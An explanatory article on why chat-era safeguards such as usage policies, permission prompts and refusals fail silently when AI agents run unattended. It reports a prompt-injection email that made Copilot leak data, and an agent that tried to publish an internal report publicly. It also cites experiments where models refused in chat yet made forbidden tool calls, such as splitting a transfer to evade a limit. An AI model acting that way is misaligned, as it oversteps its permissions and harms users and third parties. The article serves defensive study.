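# Which chatbot safeguards fail when AI agents run unattended

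## How an unattended agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that lets a person exchange written messages with a language model, a computer system that produces text in response to text. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to choose and carry out a series of actions in pursuit of a task. It acts through software tools that let it, for example, run a command, edit a file or send an email. Agents already do a good deal of programming, and businesses have begun to try them in customer service, sales and finance.

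Chatbots and agents both come with safeguards, which are rules, checks or practices meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include terms of use, a model's refusal to help with a harmful request, and a pause in which a person must approve an action. Many safeguards date from a time when most people used language models only in chat, and they depend on the conditions of chat, mainly that a person is there typing and reading. Those conditions may not hold during an unattended run, a stretch of agent work in which no person reads the steps as they happen, but the safeguards can keep operating anyway.

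### One turn and one run

Suppose the owner of a small hotel finds that the booking form on its website rejects dates in late February. The owner describes the problem to a chatbot and pastes in some code, and the model replies with a likely cause and a corrected line. This exchange of one message and one reply is called a turn. The owner can question the answer or ask again, and a bad answer cannot damage the site unless the owner copies the corrected line into it.

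When an agent receives the same complaint, a harness sits between the model and the website. The harness is the software that feeds the model its context, executes its tool calls and applies permissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls much the same thing scaffolding. The harness first combines standing instructions from the developer or the business (the system prompt), the owner's complaint and a list of available tools into one long text. The model uses that text to produce a tool call, a structured request that software executes. The first call searches the site's files for the code that checks dates. The harness compares the request with its permissions, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the whole text again, including the result, and produces the next tool call, which opens a file. Later calls edit the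 code, run a test and, because the test fails, edit the code again.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when the harness reaches a time or cost limit.

A large job can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The full record of messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning is called the transcript, and it soon grows longer than anyone wants to read. It can also outgrow what the model can take in at once. The harness may then replace the earlier part with a summary, which engineers call context compaction. At the end, the hotel owner probably sees one short message saying that the form now works.

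The harness also determines whether and when a person reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user by default to approve every file write and every command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this default meant a user could not "kick off a large task and walk away". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests. In August 2026 the company changed the default for individual and team subscribers. Unless the user chooses otherwise, a classifier now checks each tool call before it runs, in place of the user. A classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as acceptable or not. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

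### The parties

Four parties have a stake in the hotel's booking form. The developer trained the model. A business, perhaps a web-design firm, deployed it, wrote the system prompt, picked the tools and set the permissions. The user is the owner, who gave the model the task. The guests are affected by the result but never interacted with the model. One organisation can hold more than one role, as Anthropic does by training the Claude models and selling Claude Code.

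In chat, the person harmed by a bad answer is often the user. An agent's mistakes can more easily affect other people, such as someone who receives an email sent in error and never agreed to the agent's use. Some engineers therefore limit what agents can do unattended when other people are involved. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use Claude Code. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured the classifier not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, lets the agent work alone on his own code but goes back to checking by hand when it reviews a colleague's.

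Some parties also see much more of the agent's work than others. The business that runs the harness can keep the whole transcript. A developer whose model other firms reach through an API, a connection for software, sees separate requests, and Anthropic says it can't reliably join them into sessions. The user may see only the final message, and the guest sees only whether the form works.

### What sets a run going

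A chat begins when somebody types. Many agent runs, including some of the longest, begin the same way, but a timer or an incoming message can also start one.

Some agents run on a schedule. At the business-software company Gusto, according to Vorwerck, unattended jobs compile each day's notes from the systems where staff keep their code, messages and task lists. Other agents react to events. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, Anthropic found agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages, and others that sort customer service requests. The agents closest to always-on monitor computer systems during "heartbeat checks", the recurring checks by which an operator confirms that a system is still running. Agents can also start work for other agents by using tools to send them messages.

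Most of this work is routine. Anthropic had its own model score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The heartbeat monitors averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and the email monitors averaged 7.5 and 1.7. Agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 and 2.2, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. The risk scores are rough, and an agent that reads incoming mail is more exposed than its routine task suggests, because strangers can send it messages containing prompt injections, text that an agent wrongly treats as instructions.

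In all these cases, a person made a decision when setting up the schedule or connecting the mailbox, perhaps months ago. However carefully they considered the arrangement as a whole, they did not consider each message the agent now receives.

### How long agents work alone

Some figures for how long agents work unattended measure elapsed time, which is how long an agent in actual use keeps working before it stops or somebody steps in. Others measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. Researchers express that difficulty in hours of human work, so it is easy to mistake for elapsed time.

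Most observed stretches of work are short. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The change over time was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate Claude Code data, reports a similar pattern, with very short sessions on average and sessions of more than an hour for the top 0.1% of agents.

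Anthropic's timings predate the change of default. Vorwerck reported that by August 2026 Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old arrangement. Vorwerck gives no length in minutes, and multiplying the earlier 45-second median by nine would not give a reliable figure. In a customer story on Anthropic's own site, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three proposed code changes for review. The story shows only that such runs happen. An engineer at Gusto, in the same story, works in twenty-minute bursts.

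Anthropic's timings are imprecise, but a bigger problem is that they cover only interactive sessions, in which somebody was at the keyboard at least at the start. The heartbeat monitors and mail readers, which have the least human presence, work through the API, where Anthropic cannot piece a run together and so cannot report its length.

An agent can also run unattended while its user is at the computer, if the user is busy with another agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that agents in OpenAI's research organisation run for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, or about 25 hours for every eight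 a person works. Popular AI rightly warns against reading this as a threefold gain in productivity. But even if much of that time is spent waiting for programs to finish, no researcher is following the agents' activity step by step.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures task difficulty by how long human experts take. It times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This trend is more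 certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model's time horizon measures the length of tasks in hours of human work, not how long the model can work alone, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may take an agent an afternoon. An agent can also run for much longer than any of its tasks takes. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by that rule an agent that answers email for a month is doing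 many very short tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November an OpenAI figure that also uses hours of human work, with agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Task difficulty still has some bearing on how long people will leave agents alone. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for one of the leading models at the time was nearly five hours. The horizon is now several times that, and approval is no longer the default in Claude Code, so longer unattended runs look likely. Some of those runs will go badly, because a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

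### What chat safeguards take for granted

Designers of chat safeguards could rely on four assumptions. None was ever perfectly true, since people have always skimmed chatbot answers and pasted them into emails, but all four were true enough to design around.

Chatbot safeguards could rely on a person starting each exchange. An on-screen warning, an agreement to terms, and a judgment about whether a request looks malicious all require a user to be present at that moment. When an incoming email starts an agent's run, nobody reads the warning, and the text the model receives comes from someone who may never have seen the terms.

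Chatbot safeguards could assume that a person reads each output. A good deal of the safety of chat comes from readers catching mistakes such as a wrong date or an odd recommendation. Agents get this kind of review less consistently. Anthropic found signs that a person was involved, for example by reviewing or approving actions before they took effect, in 73% of tool calls on its API. That figure is an upper bound, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, so oversight was least common where the work was hardest to check. Anthropic argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every step, only being able to intervene when it matters, and experienced users of Claude Code do interrupt it more often than beginners. That is a fair argument when someone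 is watching the agent, but it doesn't apply when the agent runs unattended.

A chatbot's text has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent's tool call takes effect as soon as the harness executes it. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in that sample alone.

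Finally, one exchange with a chatbot was usually enough to judge whether a request was harmful. A harmful request tends to look harmful as written, so a model can refuse it, or a classifier can block it, after a message or two. In a long agent run, the harm may come from how the steps combine. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Putting a file on such a site is ordinary, and only the earlier steps show that this file was internal. The classifier was able to stop this because it had more information than the single command.

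### Silent failure

A silent failure occurs when a safeguard stays in place and appears to work, but no longer protects because it relies on an assumption about people that has stopped being true.

Some safeguards are missing because someone switched them off on purpose. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that disables all permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. The setting's name begins with the word "dangerously", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls it unsafe in most situations. Whoever uses it has chosen to remove the prompts and knows they are gone. Other safeguards are missing because nobody ever applied them. About a fifth of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample came from agents with no visible safeguard of any kind, though some may have had protections that Anthropic couldn't see. Where there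 really were none, the business deploying the agent has a gap, but nothing falsely indicates that a safeguard is working.

Attackers can defeat safeguards that are working. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers planted instructions in an email that made Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal a user's sensitive information. Such attacks can be hard to distinguish from silent failure, because attackers also exploit checks that have already stopped working. It helps to ask whether the safeguard would have caught an honest mistake of the same kind on the same day. If it would have, the attacker defeated it; otherwise, it had already failed before the attack.

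Some safeguards fail visibly and stop the agent. If the server that runs a classifier breaks down and the harness halts the run with an error message, the agent can't act without the classifier's protection, and somebody will find the stalled job in the morning. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to answer, the work stops, which is inconvenient but keeps the agent from continuing unsupervised.

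In an invented example, a letting agency uses a chatbot to draft replies to tenants. Under each draft, the software prints a notice to check names, dates and sums before sending. The clerks do check, and they catch a wrong date most weeks. Then the agency connects the model to its mailbox so that tenants get answers at night. The software still prints the notice under every draft and logs it, but no clerk sees the notice or the log, and the reply goes out a second later. One night a tenant gets the wrong moving-out date. Nobody attacked the system or decided to drop the check. This is a silent failure because the notice is still in place and the log looks normal, but without a clerk, nothing stops the error from reaching the tenant.

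A restaurant supplier's agent reorders stock every night. At seven each morning, the harness emails a list of the orders to the purchasing manager, who can cancel any of them until noon. In spring the list has a dozen lines, and the manager reads them all. By autumn it has four hundred, and the manager still opens the email every morning but looks only at the total.

A safeguard can fail silently for one harm while it still guards against another. The manager would still notice an order that doubled the monthly bill and cancel it, but would miss forty crates of the wrong fish at the usual price, because nobody now reads the line that lists the fish. This failure is silent because the message is still sent and opened, just as it was in spring. The failure also has no particular date, because the manager read a little less each week.

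Cases like these call for the same three questions about any safeguard, whether it is a usage policy or a test before release.

1. What does it assume about people?
2. Does that hold in an unattended run?
3. What signal would show that it does not?

A useful answer to the first question names a particular person doing a particular thing at a particular time, such as a clerk reading the draft before it goes out. "Human oversight" is too vague to be proved wrong. The second question needs evidence from actual runs, because the manual will still describe the clerk whether or not anyone reads the drafts. People tend to skip the third question, which determines whether a failure goes unnoticed. A record that the software displayed a notice doesn't work as a signal, because it looks the same whether or not anyone read the notice. The letting agency could have used the time between the notice and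 the sending of the reply. At the supplier, someone could occasionally add a wrong line to the list and check whether the manager cancels it.

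## Usage policies and terms of service

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers may and may not do with its models. The terms of service are the wider contract, which also covers matters such as payment and liability. Both bind people and companies but can't stop a tool call, so most of their protection comes from what customers do after agreeing to them. In chat, the customer who agreed to the rules types the request and reads the reply, and can apply the rules at either point.

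OpenAI used to have developers submit their applications for approval through an "App Review" process, according to the change log of its *Usage policies* (2026). In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and two weeks later it dropped registration and turned to monitoring for violations. A business can now connect an OpenAI model to its mailbox without anyone at OpenAI having reviewed the plan.

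Four current documents are relevant. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers all Anthropic products, and OpenAI's usage policies, in the version effective since 20 November 2026, cover all OpenAI products. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are the contract for individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products, including a section on "dots and agentic features".

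### Dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, budgeting and debugging computer systems among the intended tasks. In one demonstration, a dot suggested two food deliveries to a user who was working through dinner, then waited for approval before ordering.

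Users of OpenAI's dots can follow and redirect the work in an Activity View, and write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. A dot has only read-only tools when it does background research that nobody asked for. Users must always change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

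At launch, employees of Enterprise customers could use dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, only if an administrator turned them on. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were now on by default for Enterprise and available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. An employee may therefore have a dot at a firm where no administrator has considered whether to allow it. OpenAI also promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", so some of their work starts without a request from the user.

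### The clauses and their assumptions

| Clause | What it assumes | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: users are "anyone who submits inputs" | The people who supply the text know the rules | A stranger's email becomes input, though the stranger may never have heard of Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a qualified person reviews a high-risk recommendation before anyone relies on it or acts on it | A competent person is available between the output and its effect | The harness goes straight from output to effect unless someone has built in a hold |
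| Anthropic: people learn that AI helped produce advice or a decision about them | Someone writes the notice | A standard line in each message works at any hour |
| Anthropic: a consumer-facing chatbot or agent discloses that it is AI, at least at the start of a chat session or in the interface | The other person opens a session or sees the interface | An email has neither, so the notice has to go in the message |
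| Anthropic: users answer for what their agents do | The user can foresee and limit the agent's actions | The rule still applies but stops nothing during the run |
| Anthropic: a qualified person can observe dangerous equipment and stop it at any time | That person is awake and watching | Fails if nobody is there |
| Anthropic: operating limits on such equipment work independently of the model | Someone set the limits correctly beforehand | Keeps working |
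| OpenAI, usage policies: no automation of high-stakes actions without human review | Someone reviews, at a time the policy leaves open | Depends on whether the action waits for the review |
| OpenAI, terms of use: customers evaluate output before using or sharing it | Output stays put until a person uses it | The harness uses the output at once, so nobody evaluates it first |
| OpenAI, service terms: the user of a dot sets limits and reviews its actions and communications | The user has time for both | The limits hold, and the review comes afterwards if at all |
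| OpenAI, service terms: the user monitors accounts and promptly reports payment errors | The user reads the statements | The user finds a wrong payment after the money has gone |

Several of these clauses work only if there is a delay between a model's output and its effect. Chat has that delay by default, but with an agent, someone has to build the harness to hold an action until a person releases it. Anthropic's review rule implies such a hold, since the review must happen before the output takes effect, but the company leaves customers to build it.

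### An agent that rejects job applicants overnight

Suppose a chain of garden centres advertises forty seasonal jobs and connects an agent to the mailbox that receives the applications. A timer starts the agent at 1:00 a.m. By 1:40 it has read 212 applications, scored each one against the advertisement and sent 160 rejections. A recruiter finds the other 52 applicants in a spreadsheet at 9:00. One rejected applicant had the forklift licence the chain wanted but listed it under its Polish name, and the agent scored the application as if there were none.

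This is a high-risk use under Anthropic's policy, which lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". The recruiter should have reviewed the rejections before they went out, with the authority to change them. The other 52 need the same review before the chain invites anyone to an interview. Anthropic waives review for some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring. The reviewer must also have the training or experience to evaluate the output, so an engineer on night call could stop the agent but would not qualify as a reviewer without knowing something about recruitment.

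One exclusion removes the need for a reviewer when a model applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual. The chain's agent could therefore reject everyone who ticked "no" beside "Are you over 18?" without review. The exclusion doesn't cover deciding whether three summers on a market stall count as retail experience, because that requires judgment.

Anthropic also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, so the chain can work if the agent scores the applications overnight, the recruiter reviews and corrects the list during the day, and the agent then sends the emails. Applicants hear back half a day later, which hardly matters to them.

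Disclosure is easier to arrange. The chain must tell rejected applicants that AI helped produce the decision, and a sentence in the email template does that whether or not anyone is supervising the agent. The sentence would not have prevented the forklift driver's rejection, but it might have given the driver a reason to ask for a review.

An unattended agent that sends rejection letters from a template can break usage policies every night without anyone intending it. If the letters end with the recruiter's name, as they usually do, applicants will think the recruiter wrote them. A recruiter who drafted the letters in a chat would at least have seen them before signing, but an unattended agent can send them unseen. OpenAI forbids customers to represent output as human-generated, and Anthropic forbids misleading people into thinking they are dealing with a human.

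Anthropic's rule on disclosing that an agent is AI fits email less well than chat. Anthropic lists the start of a chat session and a label in the interface as the minimum, but an agent answering an email has neither. Since these are only a minimum, the sensible reading is that the notice belongs in the reply itself.

It isn't clear whether the driver is one of Anthropic's "users", because the driver's letter became input but the driver only answered a job advertisement. The policy's ban on prompt injection raises the same problem, because an applicant who hides instructions in a CV has probably never seen the ban. The chain's position is much clearer, because Anthropic holds users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through connected systems.

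If the chain's owner ran the same process with a dot on a personal ChatGPT Plus account and read every application carefully, they would comply with OpenAI's usage policies but breach its terms of use. The terms of use forbid using output about people in ways that could affect them legally or materially, such as in employment decisions, while the usage policies allow these uses with human review. Business accounts come under separate business terms, but the usage policies apply to them too.

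OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. An agent asked to find "reliable" candidates might break this rule by inferring reliability from the tone of a letter. The policies make no exception for cases where a person reviews the result.

The agent's log would show none of these problems, because it would record 212 applications read and 160 emails sent whether or not the recruiter had checked every one. As with the letting agency's replies, a better signal is the time between each score and the email that followed, along with the name of whoever released the email. A two-second gap in the middle of the night proves that nobody reviewed the rejection, but a longer gap doesn't prove that somebody did, since reviewers sometimes approve without reading.

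### From decisions to actions

A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* saved in November 2025 prohibits automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". Until November 2026, the chain could have argued that this rule did not apply, on the grounds that its managers made the decision when they wrote the scoring criteria and that the agent only sent the emails.

The current version prohibits automating "high-stakes actions" without human review. OpenAI counts decisions, transactions, submissions and any other steps as actions if they materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or something of similar weight. Employment is one of the areas it names. Sending a job applicant a rejection appears to be such an action, whoever made the decision.

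The new wording suits agents better than a rule about decisions. Such a rule worked for chatbots because a person still had to decide whether to act on the output. A chatbot could recommend that a landlord turn down a tenant, but the landlord had to send the letter. An agent may submit a form or move money partway through a task, when nobody would say they had made a decision.

In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (July 2025), OpenAI told users not to "automate actions like stock trading". For decisions about employment, credit and other sensitive matters, it required only "human involvement", which an employer could have claimed to provide by setting up the agent.

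OpenAI's change log presents the latest revision as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses, so the company may think the old wording already covered actions. The policy still does not define "human review", so a recruiter who skimmed the rejections the next morning could claim to have reviewed them. Anthropic, by contrast, requires a qualified reviewer who can change the outcome and who sees the recommendation before it takes effect.

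Anthropic has changed the scope of its rules more than once. Its 2024 policy required a qualified professional to review high-risk outputs. In August 2025 the company limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses, which excluded much of what businesses do. The present text applies them to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation". The garden-centre chain, whose applicants never use the software, could have argued in 2025 that the requirements did not apply to it, but it can no longer do so.

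### Which clauses prevent harm

Most of these clauses only determine who is at fault afterwards and don't affect what the agent does while it runs unattended. This is true of Anthropic's rule that users answer for their agents and OpenAI's rule that users are responsible for what dots do and share on their behalf. The duty to monitor accounts for wrong payments also helps only after a payment has been made, though calling the bank early may recover the money.

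OpenAI's terms of use also cap its liability to an individual customer at $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, except where the law requires more. None of these arrangements helps the forklift driver, who has no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

Blame can prevent harm indirectly, because an employer that expects to answer for wrongful rejections has a reason to configure its agent carefully. But this depends on someone discovering them, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. Anthropic can warn customers who breach its policy, or limit, suspend or end their access, but it also has to detect the breach first.

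Anthropic's rules for physical equipment are much better suited to unattended use. They apply to hardware, such as vehicles, presses and heating elements, that could injure someone and acts on a model's output without human approval. One rule requires that a person be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The others work without anyone there. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself or a controller independent of the model must limit quantities such as speed, force and temperature. If an agent sets a bakery oven to 400 degrees and the controller's maximum is 250, the oven goes no higher than 250.

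These limits don't prevent every harm. A maximum temperature can prevent a fire but not an undercooked batch, and Anthropic counts food poisoning among the harms to guard against in industrial processes. Stopping on disconnection doesn't help when the connection works but the command is wrong. Even so, unlike a duty to review, these limits give some protection when everyone has gone home for the night.

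The chain could protect its applicants in the same way. Its mail server could hold every rejection until a named recruiter released it. Because the server would enforce the hold separately, an error by the model could not remove it. Custom Rules give users of dots something similar when they require approval for an action, and the restriction of unrequested research to read-only tools works without any approval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires customers to install this kind of hold for decisions about people. With one in place, rejections that nobody reviewed would stay unsent in a queue, where somebody would eventually find them.

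### Whether the user should answer for the run

The case for holding the user responsible is good. The chain chose the task, connected the mailbox and let the agent send emails when it could have limited it to drafting them. It knows which jobs need a forklift licence, and it benefits from cheaper hiring. The developer knows little of this and, if the chain's agent works through an API, may see only separate requests. A developer that had to answer for every rejection would need to inspect its customers' recruitment or forbid them to use its models for hiring.

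The usual objection to human review is that people can't keep up with the agent. The agent processed 212 applications in forty minutes, while the recruiter, at three minutes each, would need more than ten hours to review them. A firm with that much recruiter time available after every run would have less need of the agent.

In hiring, speed alone is not a serious obstacle because the emails can wait, but the number of applications is harder to handle. The recruiter could read the applications close to the cut-off score and a random sample of the rest, using the sample to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. This would not satisfy Anthropic's rule, though many managers would consider it a sensible check. The rule requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation before the customer acts on it, and has no exception for sampling. A firm that follows the rule strictly loses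 some of the savings that made the agent attractive, so it is tempted to keep the rule as official policy but stop doing the reviews.

Other work can't wait for a person to approve it. If an agent repairs faults on a company's network overnight, holding each repair until morning defeats the purpose. The user can oversee the agent only by setting limits the evening before.

OpenAI's service terms for dots leave room for users to review a dot's actions afterward. They require the user to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions and limits as well as review of actions and communications, but they don't specify when the review must happen. The terms of use require customers to evaluate output before using or sharing it, but the service terms prevail where the two conflict. A Plus subscriber whose dot answers routine emails all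 night could therefore argue that setting sensible limits and checking the sent folder in the morning are enough. That argument would fail under the usage policies for a dot that rejects job applicants, at least if the review those policies require has to happen before the email is sent.

It is fair to hold users responsible to the extent that they control what happens. The service terms start from the statement that "you decide how to use dots", including what access and authority to give them. That is true of someone who connects a mailbox and writes the rules for it, but it is a weaker reason to blame the chain when the model misreads a Polish licence, an error the chain had no particular reason to expect. The chain could have guarded against such errors in general by not letting the agent send rejections on its own. But OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to know how often their models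 make these errors, and their terms still make the customer responsible for catching them.

### Duties under EU law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. The provider must design the software so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. The employer using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

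The Act's disclosure duty for AI systems that deal directly with people kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Providers must design these systems to tell people, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If an agent emails an applicant, its first message should therefore include the notice.

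## Refusals in conversation and refusals in action

Usage policies depend on customers to apply them, but a model can itself refuse a request it judges harmful, so refusals should work even when nobody is present. However, developers have trained models to refuse mainly in conversation. In several experiments from 2026, models that refused a request in chat often carried it out when they had tools.

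### How models learn to refuse

After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. It will write a forged prescription about as readily as a cake recipe. Developers change this in a later stage called post-training. In one common method, direct preference optimization, each training example consists of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If the request is for a forged prescription, the preferred answer declines and the rejected answer supplies the text. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one and less likely to give answers like the rejected one. With enough examples, the model also declines harmful requests that were not among them. Developers include harmless requests too, so that the model does not learn to refuse those.

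Refusal was a reasonable safeguard in chat because a chatbot could only produce text. Even if the model wrote a prescription when it should have refused, someone still had to take it to a pharmacy.

An agent's text and tool calls are separate outputs, and the harness executes a call even if the accompanying text is a refusal. Anyone who relies on chat refusals to safeguard an agent assumes that a model that refuses to describe a harmful act will also refuse to carry it out.

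### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the assumption on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to the models in three ways: as a chat message, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure to comply. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record, place a trade or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving a required approval blank.

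The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. Gupta and colleagues then counted how many of the requests each model had refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. Without added pressure, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat and made a forbidden call on about 150 of those 289. Pressure raised Qwen's share to 66% but made much less difference to the other four models.

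Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because it mainly reflects how little the model used tools at all. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

In this experiment, the tool versions of a request name particular tools and the chat version does not, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the request fixed and changed the instructions and tools around it one step at a time. They tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. Instructions that encouraged the model to act as an agent made little difference when it had no tools. Refusals fell when the model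 could see the tools, even though it was told to answer in ordinary prose, and fell again when the instructions told it to act.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible, told to answer in prose | Refused with tools, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
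| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B refused at almost the same rate in chat. With tools and an instruction to act, Gemma still refused two thirds of the tasks, and Llama a tenth. Another model judged the chat answers, while a program checked for the harmful call in the tool conditions. This difference in scoring could explain part of a small drop, but hardly Llama's drop of 84 points.

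A third experiment used requests that were not malicious. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of runs on plain requests and 85% on ambiguous ones. In one example, the model declined in chat to move $2,000 because of the limit. With the tool, it said it would make two transfers of $1,000 and then made them.

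The second model, Mistral 7B, went from 0% on plain requests to 76% on ambiguous ones. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in its results section, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 2% to 18% of runs in three of the categories. Only Llama therefore shows a clear rise from zero. Even for Llama, the comparison is between what the model wrote without tools and what it did with them, since a model without tools cannot transfer money.

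These were mostly small or older models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It found 219 runs that contained both a refusal and a forbidden tool call, even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had already made a forbidden call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

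Whether these refusals failed depends on the harm they were meant to prevent. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after the tool calls had ended, and left out any run in which that message revealed personal data, so the person asking received no personal data in the runs they counted. The refusal kept that person from seeing a patient's file, for example, but it came too late to prevent harm caused by the call itself, such as exporting a confidential document.

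Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. As with Command R, Claude appeared safer mostly because it acted less.

### Where the refusal gets lost

One possible explanation is that a model choosing among tools no longer registers that the request is harmful. The evidence is mostly against this.

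Each layer of a model represents a request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and researchers can score any new request by how far its list lies along that direction. Earlier research found that a direction of this kind largely controls whether a chat model refuses, so it became known as the refusal direction.

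Gupta and colleagues found that the score dropped in four of their five models when tools were available. They also compared requests that led to a forbidden call with requests that did not. In such a pair, the request that led to the forbidden call had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

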